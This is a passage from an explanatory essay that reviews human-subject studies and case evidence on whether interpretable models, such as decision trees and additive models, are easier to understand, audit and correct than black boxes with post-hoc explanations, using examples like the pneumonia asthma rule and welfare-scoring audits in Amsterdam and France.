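Some later results are more favourable. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to decide whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. One group worked without a model, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update. As in the apartment experiments,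 all the groups with a model saw predictions from the same one, which was wrong on two of the ten emails each person saw.

On those emails, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Seeing inside the model helped people resist its errors here, possibly because a reader can check a concept against the case. If the model marks an email as having no time pressure when the email demands payment by noon, the reader can see the mistake. A reader can't check the $350,000 for a bathroom in the same way, because it is a general rule that no single apartment can contradict.

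The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the group that could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. In a second study, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, and neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group when the model was wrong.

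People also left most of the model's concept errors uncorrected. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones in the bird study, and 22% and 9% in the email study. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the interactive group in the bird study was right 86% of the time overall, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer. But those who used the feature may have been more motivated to begin with, and leaving out the others made no difference in the email study. In Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark, simulated experts raised the accuracy of such models, but they never had to decide whether a correction was worth the effort.

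People may need to know only which facts a model uses. In experiments on forecasting product demand, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (*Management Science*) found that people tended to average their own view with the algorithm's, even when they had information it lacked. Telling them which features the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, although the algorithm remained a black box. A list of features suits the broken leg problem because it shows people which information the model lacks. In the apartment experiments, adding coefficients to similar information made people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

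Practice with a model's errors may also help people catch them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that its curves would contain implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. They warned 42 participants that the model was imperfect and gave them feedback on 16 practice cases, half of which the model predicted badly. In the test, the participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121.

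They were much worse at saying where the model went wrong. When asked to pick the range of a feature in which it made large errors, they chose correctly about a third of the time, compared with a sixth for guessing. They may have corrected many predictions simply because they knew that few people cycle in a gale. Every participant saw the model's curves, so the study cannot show whether the curves helped. The researchers had set out to compare two aids for reading the curves, a chatbot and written guidance, and found no significant difference between them.

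### Anticipating a driving agent's failures

The studies so far concern single predictions. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested whether people could foresee the failures of a control agent, a neural network that drives a car in a racing game. The method adds a prototype layer to an agent that has already learned to drive. As in ProtoPNet, the layer compares the current view with stored examples. Each is a scene that represents an action such as braking or turning left, and the similarity scores determine what the car does. The agent drove about as well with the layer as without it.

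*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) is an earlier paper on such agents, in which people chose the stored scenes. Kenny and colleagues reported that users were better at judging when to trust these agents than when to trust black boxes. Vamshi and Yang choose the scenes automatically by finding the training examples closest to a learned representative of each action.

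Two groups of 25 people saw 20 driving situations and rated how safely the car would drive in each on a five-point scale. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in the ten situations from the ordinary game, and both groups gave similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which came from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles. People who had seen the prototypes rated these situations as less safe, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

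This is the opposite of the apartment result, but it may have a similar explanation. Unlike a column of coefficients, the prototypes are pictures of familiar roads that a reader can compare with a new one. The comparison draws attention to whatever is unusual about the new road, much as the red message did for the three-bathroom apartments.

However, the study is small, and Vamshi and Yang don't report a significance test for the difference. The mention of millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident in the car. Because the car drove safely in every familiar situation and failed in every unfamiliar one, participants could do well by distrusting anything that looked new. A test that included unfamiliar roads where the car drove safely would show whether prototypes help people predict what the car will do or only make them more cautious.

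## Do people understand interpretable models better than explained black boxes?

Organisations that decide against an interpretable model often attach a post-hoc explanation to a black box instead. The apartment-price experiments did not test this alternative, because their black box had no explanation. Researchers measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, change an input so that the output changes, or name the most important feature.

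### A survey of teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of model by surveying 336 people in the United States who might plausibly use them. Half worked in schools and half in the property business. The school workers saw models that predict whether a student will fail the final year of high school, so that the school can offer tutoring. The property workers saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can decide which houses to inspect.

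Each person used one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with a diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some people also received a SHAP chart, which showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. SHAP is a popular post-hoc method based on Shapley values.

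For each model, people first predicted its output for one student or house. They then saw another case with the model's output and named the feature most important to the model overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

In both surveys, people did about equally well with interpretable models and black boxes, with no significant difference on either task. But both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood these models less well. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people. They also argue that a person can learn what a model does without knowing how it works, much as people use a television without knowing how it produces a picture.

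### Four displays behind two averages

These comparisons combine displays that worked very differently. In the school survey, the share of people who gave a model an average confusion rating of at least 4 out of 5 was as follows:

| Display | People who found it confusing |
|---|---|
| Linear formula | 41 of 77 (53%) |
| Random forest with SHAP chart | 35 of 91 (38%) |
| Decision tree | 22 of 83 (27%) |
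| Random forest alone | 14 of 69 (20%) |

Most of the confusion about interpretable models here came from the formula. The tree confused a smaller share of people than the explained black box did, but the property workers rated the forest with SHAP as significantly less confusing than the tree.

The averages also obscure a difference in how well people predicted the models' outputs. Property workers with the tree did significantly better than those with the formula (p = 0.002) or the forest alone (p < 0.001). Those with SHAP did best, but their lead over the tree was not significant (p = 0.09). This gives a tax office some reason to prefer a tree to an unexplained forest. In the school survey, no other display differed significantly from the tree on this task.

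To test for information overload, Bell and colleagues compared school workers who found a model confusing with those who did not. The confused people were worse at predicting the output, except when they had the forest alone. This is weak evidence that the extra information did harm, because people who find such tasks difficult would probably report more confusion and make more mistakes however much information they had.

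### How strong is the evidence of no difference?

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two classes of model, but that does not prove the two are equal. Their test counted only the people who got one of their two predictions right and the other wrong. Their figures imply that each survey had 33 such people, split 20 to 13 between the classes. Among 160 people, that is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be as large as 11 points in the same direction, or about 3 points in the other.

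The black boxes were also partly transparent, because everyone learned how important each feature was to the model overall. On the screens for the forest without SHAP, darker rows marked the more important features, so the second task was fairly easy for people with the forest alone. They only had to find the darkest row. People with a tree or formula had the same information, but they also had a diagram or coefficients that could lead them to a different answer. The second task therefore partly measured whether people could ignore what the interpretable model showed them.

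Some participants also misunderstood the second task. It asked which feature mattered most in the model as a whole, but they named the one that mattered most for the single student or house they were shown. Bell and colleagues admit this and conclude that the scores are probably too low. The misunderstanding would have affected scores for the trees more than for the SHAP charts. In the SHAP charts, the most important feature for a single case was almost always the most important overall, so people who misread the question usually still answered correctly. In a tree, the feature that decides a particular case may be far from the most important one overall.

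Bell and colleagues add that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand, but their results give this limited support. Among the quarter of houses that each model rated most likely to exceed the price threshold, the best black box was right about 85% of the time and the best interpretable model about 78%. But that black box was XGBoost, not the random forest, which was right about 78% of the time, the same as the decision tree. Over all houses, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by only about one percentage point.

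### Mistaking the root for the most important feature

People given the decision tree were the worst at naming the most important feature. Bell and colleagues report that these participants often chose the feature in the tree's first question or in one of the last questions on a branch, even though the instructions showed which features were important.

A decision tree can test a feature several times, so the most important feature may not be the one at the root, though the root is a natural choice because every case is tested there. Suppose a tree for apartment prices tests the number of bathrooms first, then floor area on both branches. The two tests of floor area may together do more to separate cheap apartments from expensive ones than the single test of bathrooms. The usual measure of importance adds up the contributions of all the tests of a feature, so floor area would then rank first.

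The evidence comes mostly from the tree in the property survey. In the school survey, 65 of the 83 people with the tree chose the student's first-year grade, as did nearly everyone with the formula or SHAP. In the property survey, 30 of the 76 people with the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground and 20 chose the house's grade, a rating of its quality. So at most 30 of them can have chosen the root. By contrast, about 85% of the people with the formula or SHAP chose the house's grade.

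Some of those who chose a question near the end of a branch may have misunderstood the task and given an answer that makes sense for an individual case, which the last question on a path often decides. The mistake about the root is harder to explain this way. That mistake also lends some support to Marques-Silva's argument that a tree can draw attention to the wrong features, at least when people want to know what a model relies on overall.

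### When people do the model's arithmetic

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, did find clear differences between models. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The inputs were two to five numbers with names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could use outside knowledge to guess the output.

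Participants followed the tree like a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that listed what to multiply and add. They then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output, without space to redo the calculation. Slack and colleagues compare the participants to a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and then argue that a small change in the facts would have altered it.

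| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The tree was significantly better than both other models on every measure. Logistic regression was not significantly easier to calculate than the neural network, but people were better with it at saying what would happen when the input changed. They did no better than guessing on that task with the neural network.

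These results support the usual ranking of models, but even with the tree, the easiest model, more than a third of participants got at least one of the two questions wrong. The ranking of logistic regression may be partly due to the worksheet, which asked people to turn their total into a probability and check whether it was above 0.5. Someone who understood the model could have skipped this step and had fewer chances to make a mistake, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero.

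The neural network had no post-hoc explanation. Participants had to compute its output by hand, which took some of them more than half an hour, and nobody would use a neural network this way. The experiment therefore shows that trees are easier to simulate than neural networks, which few people doubted. It doesn't show that trees are easier to understand than neural networks with post-hoc explanations.

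The same model can be easier or harder to read depending on its layout. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each. Participants, who had little experience with such models, answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables. A tree, a set of rules and a table can all represent the same predictions, so a model built as a tree need not be shown to people as one.

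### The same diagram as a model and as an explanation

People can also learn to predict black boxes from post-hoc explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people who tried to predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. On tabular data, LIME improved people's predictions for both original and altered inputs. Explanations based on prototypes helped with altered inputs. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation helps, and the same may be true of the confusion ratings in Bell and colleagues' surveys.

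Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two most common formats for interpretable models as explanations of a neural network. One group saw a decision tree with two or three levels, another saw the weights of a linear model with three or six features, and a third saw a mixture. The 340 participants predicted how the network would classify wines or mushrooms, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. They then tried to reverse the classification by changing one feature.

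The better format depended on the data. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree correctly predicted the network's output 79% of the time, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. For wine, the weights worked better when people had to rely on memory, with 72% correct compared with 64% for the tree. A weighted sum fits the wine data fairly well, while the mushroom data have more complicated patterns that suit a tree.

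Interviews with 24 students help explain the effect of memory. Students who used a tree had to remember each question and its threshold, and some compared a feature with the wrong number. Many students who used weights made their judgements without calculating. They noticed which features counted for or against a judgement, and adjusted their sense of how much each one mattered as they saw more examples. That rough knowledge is easier to remember than a sequence of thresholds. A user who reads a model once during training and then works from memory may therefore do better with weights, even if a tree is easier to follow when it is in view.

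This experiment compares ways of presenting information rather than interpretable models with black boxes, because the network was the model and the tree only approximated it. The researchers chose test cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. If the tree had been the model, participants would have seen the same diagram and would probably have been able to read it about as well.

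The approximation matters more when people want to change an outcome. With wine, people with the tree reversed the network's judgement only 27% of the time, compared with 44% for people with the weights. Some of the students had changed a feature just enough to cross a threshold in the tree. A reader could check exactly where such a change leads if the tree were the model, but this tree only approximates a network, whose threshold may be somewhere else. Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulation of their participants suggests that this happened, because larger changes succeeded more often and the tree represented the network's threshold for wine poorly. This supports Rudin's concern about unfaithful explanations, since people can read an explanation correctly and still get the wrong result.

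### Does expertise help?

Most people in these experiments had no training in machine learning, but data scientists also had trouble understanding interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two tools to look for common problems in a model, then surveyed 197 more. One tool draws the shape functions of additive models, and the other draws SHAP charts. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and used them in ways the designers did not intend. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

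The result counts against both approaches, because one tool displays an interpretable model and the other explains black boxes. An additive model's curves show exactly what the model computes, but professionals still misread them. In a follow-up, Kaur and colleagues (2024) say that several studies have found the same misuse and excessive trust among practitioners and lay users.

Expertise can help when the display suits the question. In the small study of conditional feature plots, participants with more machine learning experience did better than the rest with the new plots, but no better with the heatmaps. The AI researchers who saw bare log-odds coefficients still struggled.

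Subject experts such as doctors, teachers and estate agents know what to expect of a patient, a student or a house, and may notice when a curve contradicts it. But they can misread the scale of a plot. For example, one medical expert thought the curves for newborn babies showed absolute risks. The teachers and property workers in Bell and colleagues' study had relevant jobs, but could still be confused by formulas or trees. A good test of expertise would give the same plots to doctors and data scientists, and ask each group what the model computes and whether it makes medical sense.

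### Do people use a model more when they can see its curves?

Understanding a model may also make people more willing to rely on it. Many people avoid algorithms they have seen make mistakes, even when the algorithms predict better than people do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel et al., 2025) tested whether seeing an additive model's curves would reduce this reluctance. In the study, 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals and earned more for smaller errors. The model used six familiar features, such as temperature and time of day, and all participants knew that its predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

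About half the participants saw the model's curves before they began. Of the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60% of those who had not. Across all participants, the average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions was a much simpler change and had a larger effect. When they could adjust predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Those who could adjust them also made smaller errors. If an organisation only wants its staff to use a good model, giving them some control over its predictions seems more effective than showing them its curves.

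The curves may have helped slightly. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors in all three versions of the task, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would need almost 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. People saw the curves only once, before they knew that they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied or understood them. The comparison group had no explanation, so we cannot tell from the results whether the curves work better or worse than SHAP charts.

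### Following a tree without understanding it

A person can sometimes predict a model's output without knowing what the model is doing. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then fitted decision trees to copy their moves. One tree scored about as many points as the network it copied. The researchers gave 50 people this tree and four situations from the game, and asked which move the tree would make.

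The tree tests 16 unnamed features, which are numbers that the network computes from the screen. On one path, the tree outputs move 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone who can compare numbers can follow this path, but they cannot tell from it whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost, because the features do not correspond to anything they would recognise in the game. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

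Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and hope to add descriptions later. Their test measured only whether people could follow the questions, how long they took and how much they trusted the tree. Nobody tried to predict the network's moves from a post-hoc explanation or from watching it play, so the experiment cannot show that the tree made the agent easier to understand.

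The participants also worked from a smaller tree than the one that played the game. Qian and colleagues cut the printed tree to three levels to make it readable and based their questions on that version, but the score they report is for the full tree. A reader who fully understood the printed tree could therefore still be wrong about what the full tree would do in some situations.

### Why the studies disagree

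The results disagree less when people face the same task. People predicted outputs better with a tree, where they can trace a path, than with a linear model in Slack and colleagues' experiment, the property survey and the mushroom task. The exception was the wine task, where people working from memory did better with the linear model's weights. People asked to name the most important feature did better with formulas and charts that give each feature a single number, and worst with the tree. A bank clerk who applies a policy and a regulator who wants to know whether income matters more than age could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

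A model's size also matters, but perhaps less than how much of it a person has to read. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, gave 69 people 98 questions about trees of different shapes. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was how deep into the tree people had to go to answer it. Slack and colleagues similarly found that participants made more mistakes with trees when the path required more operations. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between their simpler and more complex explanations, but their largest tree had only three levels. None of these experiments used a tree containing hundreds of questions, so they provide little evidence about the large models that a bank or hospital might train.

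The participants also differed in their preparation. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a short comprehension test after a tutorial, almost as many as they kept. Their results therefore describe people who can read a simple tree or set of weights when someone explains the format. A much smaller share of customers or patients may be able to use the same explanation without a tutorial. Bell and colleagues' participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, which left little time to learn an unfamiliar formula.

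The result probably depends most on what the comparison group saw. Slack and colleagues compared the tree with a neural network that people had to calculate by hand, and people did much better with the tree. Bell and colleagues compared the tree with a forest whose important features were already displayed. When the forest also had a SHAP chart, people predicted its output about as well as the tree's and were significantly better at naming its most important feature. These results are compatible because a readable model has a large advantage over a black box that people must work out for themselves, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when they are given a good summary of the black box.

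Prior knowledge can also make a black box look easier to understand than it is. Even without reading the model, a teacher can expect that a student with poor first-year grades is likely to fail. If the model also predicts failure, the teacher will guess its output correctly and seem to understand it. Slack and colleagues prevented this by removing all meaning from the features, which made their task fairer but less like real work.

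Common sense doesn't help people predict what a model will do when it behaves strangely. With the three-bathroom apartment, for example, it led people using a black box to misjudge the model's prediction. Bell and colleagues used only four randomly chosen cases in each survey, so their participants may not have seen any predictions that would surprise a teacher or an estate agent. A stronger comparison would deliberately include such cases and give people either a readable model or an equally accurate black box with a post-hoc explanation.

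## What does a transparent model offer if its users do not understand it?

Most people in these experiments spent only a few minutes with an unfamiliar model, but an engineer or auditor can spend weeks studying one before anybody relies on it. If they find and remove a fault, every later patient or applicant benefits without reading anything. On this view, it matters little that front-line users read models badly, provided someone competent can inspect the exact model. In a small example from the apartment-price experiments, the researchers read the formula's coefficients and discovered that it overvalued extra bathrooms.

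### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the United States trained several models in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, which on one dataset had an AUC (a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learns rules from data learned, strangely, that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

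Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but in the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors thought this pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing problems and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This early, aggressive treatment more than offset their added risk. The records therefore showed their risk with treatment, but the hospitals needed to know their risk if sent home. A model that reproduced the pattern might have kept asthma patients out of hospital.

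An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this problem. The test patients came from the same records, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their outcomes better.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

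Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 features and ten feature pairs on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its plots again showed a lower risk for people with asthma, and also for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana adds heart disease. The rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers had therefore been right to worry that the neural network had further faults, although nobody confirmed that it had these ones.

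The plots also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every rate in that range as 0.

The case is good evidence that experts can find dangerous faults by reading a model. But the readers were machine-learning researchers who could ask doctors for an explanation, and they found the asthma pattern in a different model from the one they had hoped to use. An organisation could likewise read a simple model to find faults in its data and then deploy a corrected black box, but it wouldn't know whether the black box had learned other harmful patterns that did not appear in the simple model.

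Someone also has to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care should keep the asthma effect because it makes the predictions more accurate. The effect is a fault only when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit.

### Editing the model

An additive model is easy to edit because each feature's effect is in a separate term. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose the term contributes −0.3 to the log-odds for a patient whose total is −2.2:

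| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As trained (−0.3) | −2.2 | 10% |
| Deleted (0) | −1.9 | 13% |
| Redrawn (+0.3) | −1.6 | 17% |

Because each term's average contribution is zero, deleting one does not push the scores up or down overall.

The expert still has to decide how much risk to add, and can't work this out from the records because most of the asthma patients in them received aggressive treatment. An edited model would probably also look less accurate on the old records, in which people with asthma survived more often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues report no test of an edited model, so the case shows that editing is possible but not how well it works.

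Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing, may carry some of the same information, and their curves can change when asthma is no longer available to the model. He recommends keeping features like asthma in the data, so that an expert can see what the model has learned from them and remove it afterwards. He gives the same advice for race and gender. But if training has divided an effect among several correlated features, editing one curve removes only part of it.

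Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they accept that experts cannot examine so many terms carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. Often fewer than 100 terms matter for a single patient, so sorting makes individual predictions easier to read. But a harmful term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed near the bottom of the overall list.

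### Questions that a program can answer exactly

Experts can also have a program examine the model. For a decision tree, the program can easily check whether some facts are sufficient for a prediction. The facts are sufficient if every leaf with a different prediction requires something that contradicts them, so the program only has to check those leaves.

In the tic-tac-toe tree, three leaves predict no win. Two of them require that X does not hold the top right, and the other requires that X does not hold the bottom right. So if X holds both corners, the tree predicts a win.

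To find an irreducible set of facts, the program starts with all of them and tries removing each in turn, putting a fact back only if the remaining facts are no longer sufficient. With n features, this takes n checks. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is much harder. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that no polynomial-time method can do this for trees unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

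A neural network has no list of leaves to check. If 30 yes-or-no features can vary, there are more than a billion possible cases, and no known method can always rule out an exception quickly. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about different types of model. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that no known method is fast for every model.

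| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts sufficient for the prediction? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set of facts? | hard | fast | harder still |
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse the prediction? | fast | fast | hard |
| How many of the cases that match these facts get a positive prediction? | fast | hard | hard |

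Defenders of simple models can point to a precise advantage in these results. A bank that uses a tree can tell any refused applicant the smallest number of changes that would lead to approval, and be certain the answer is right. With a neural network, it may have to settle for an approximate answer. The table does not rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for one of the questions.

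Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable, and the two sometimes clearly differ. Bassan, Amir and colleagues proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that such questions become hard when just two linear models vote on a prediction, but stay manageable for a small number of decision trees. Yet a person could probably read two short formulas more easily than three trees with hundreds of decision points each.

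Bassan and colleagues point out that the designer of an additive model can make several hard questions easy by dividing continuous features such as age into a few ranges. The 2026 paper *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* presents an algorithm for models whose curves come from small neural networks. After some preparatory work on each curve, the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient set, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

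Interactions between features can remove this advantage. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard as for an ordinary neural network, even when each term can combine only a small, fixed number of features. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little, or if the explanation has to meet a stricter standard.

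The stricter standard lets a program analyse each term separately, but it can make explanations longer. Suppose one term contributes −2 when a feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another contributes 3 and −2 respectively. Their total is 1 either way, so the feature cannot change the decision. Under the stricter standard, each term may use a different value of the feature, which gives a worst case of −2 − 2 = −4. The explanation then has to include the feature even though it makes no difference.

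### Guarantees for black boxes

Similar guarantees are now available for some black boxes. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, explain image classifiers by finding pixels that are sufficient for a prediction. Their program calculates limits on how far the network's output could move if certain pixels changed, and leaves those pixels out of the explanation if it can prove from the limits that no other class would overtake the predicted one. The method worked on a ResNet, a common type of image network for which exact methods are too slow.

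The result is a post-hoc explanation of a black box, backed by a proof. But the proof covers only changes within a chosen range, such as a small shift in each pixel's brightness, whereas the check on a tree covers every possible case. The calculated limits are also conservative, so the explanation may include pixels it doesn't need. Like a saliency map, a set of pixels shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there.

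A simpler method would probably also have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia case. An analyst could switch asthma on and off in each patient's record, see how a neural network's prediction changed, and then do the same for the other 45 features. But the effect of asthma in a neural network can differ from patient to patient, depending on the rest of the record. In an additive model without interactions involving asthma, one plot shows the whole effect, and an expert who wants to remove it knows exactly what to change.

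### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

These advantages matter more because, on many tabular datasets, readable models predict as well as black boxes. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a comparison on nearly 100 standard datasets from fields such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model, such as a small decision tree or simple linear model, could replace a black box with no loss of accuracy.

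The black box did better on the other 30% or so of the datasets, and the count does not show whether the simple model's losses were trivial or serious. An organisation can train both kinds of model to find out which group its problem belongs to, and the summary recommends using the simple one as a benchmark. Black boxes may be better for images, audio and video, where the features are not meaningful facts.

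Additive models did well in both of Caruana and colleagues' hospital tasks. For pneumonia, the version with feature pairs scored 0.858 on the measure of separation, ahead of boosted trees at 0.849 and random forests at 0.846. For readmission, it scored 0.7833 and boosted trees scored 0.7835. But the readmission model needed 4,456 terms, too many for a doctor to read as a whole. The comparison on nearly 100 datasets used much smaller models, so it is better evidence for models that people could read.

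### An audit that needed more than the model

Two recent welfare cases show what outsiders can learn from a transparent model. The first is Smart Check, an additive model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. None of its 15 features was gender or ethnic background. The city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model would make clear which data had led to an application being flagged.

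The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documentation. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, its reporters explain that they also needed to know what had happened to real applicants to check the city's claims. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. The table shows the results for the original model.

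| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged across the two groups. It retrained the model with different weights on the past cases, which removed most of the gap in tests. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. The city shelved the project that November.

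An auditor could not have calculated any of these figures from the model's curves. They depend on how the 15 features differ between groups and on which applications really contained mistakes, and neither fact is part of the model. The same tests would have worked on a black box. The curves might have helped the city find the cause of the bias, but Lighthouse Reports does not trace the bias to any of them.

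### What campaigners learned from published coefficients

Reading the model contributed more in France. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, scores households to decide which to inspect. A version that CNAF (2025) presented to its ethics committee had 17 variables, few enough for a person to go through one by one. For years, though, outsiders could not see the version in use. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained code for some versions in 2023, and in 2024 a coalition of fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026.

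In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, the claimants use the coefficients as evidence. Each coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which a variable multiplies the odds, so a ratio above 1 raises a household's score. The claimants argue that the model discriminates directly because some variables tied to legally protected characteristics have odds ratios above 1. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that calculating a benefit is different from choosing whom to inspect.

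The coefficients can't settle this legal dispute, but both sides can see which variables it concerns. With a black box, they might first have had to argue whether the model used those variables, as happened with race and COMPAS.

For their claim of *indirect* discrimination, the claimants needed data on outcomes, as the reporters in Amsterdam had. They rely on an internal CNAF study that compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all recipients. People receiving income support or housing aid, among others, were over-represented in the top group. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable. La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release of the code but wrote that "transparency alone is not enough".

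The claimants' access to the model also remained incomplete. The case began with an older version, and they were still waiting for that version's coefficients when they filed their brief.

None of this required the model's everyday users to understand it. According to CNAF, inspectors work from a list of files sorted by score but do not see the scores themselves. A benefit recipient could in principle use the published programs to calculate their own score, but few people have the skill or time. Lawyers and campaigners read the coefficients on recipients' behalf, so recipients will benefit only if the court or the agency acts on those findings.
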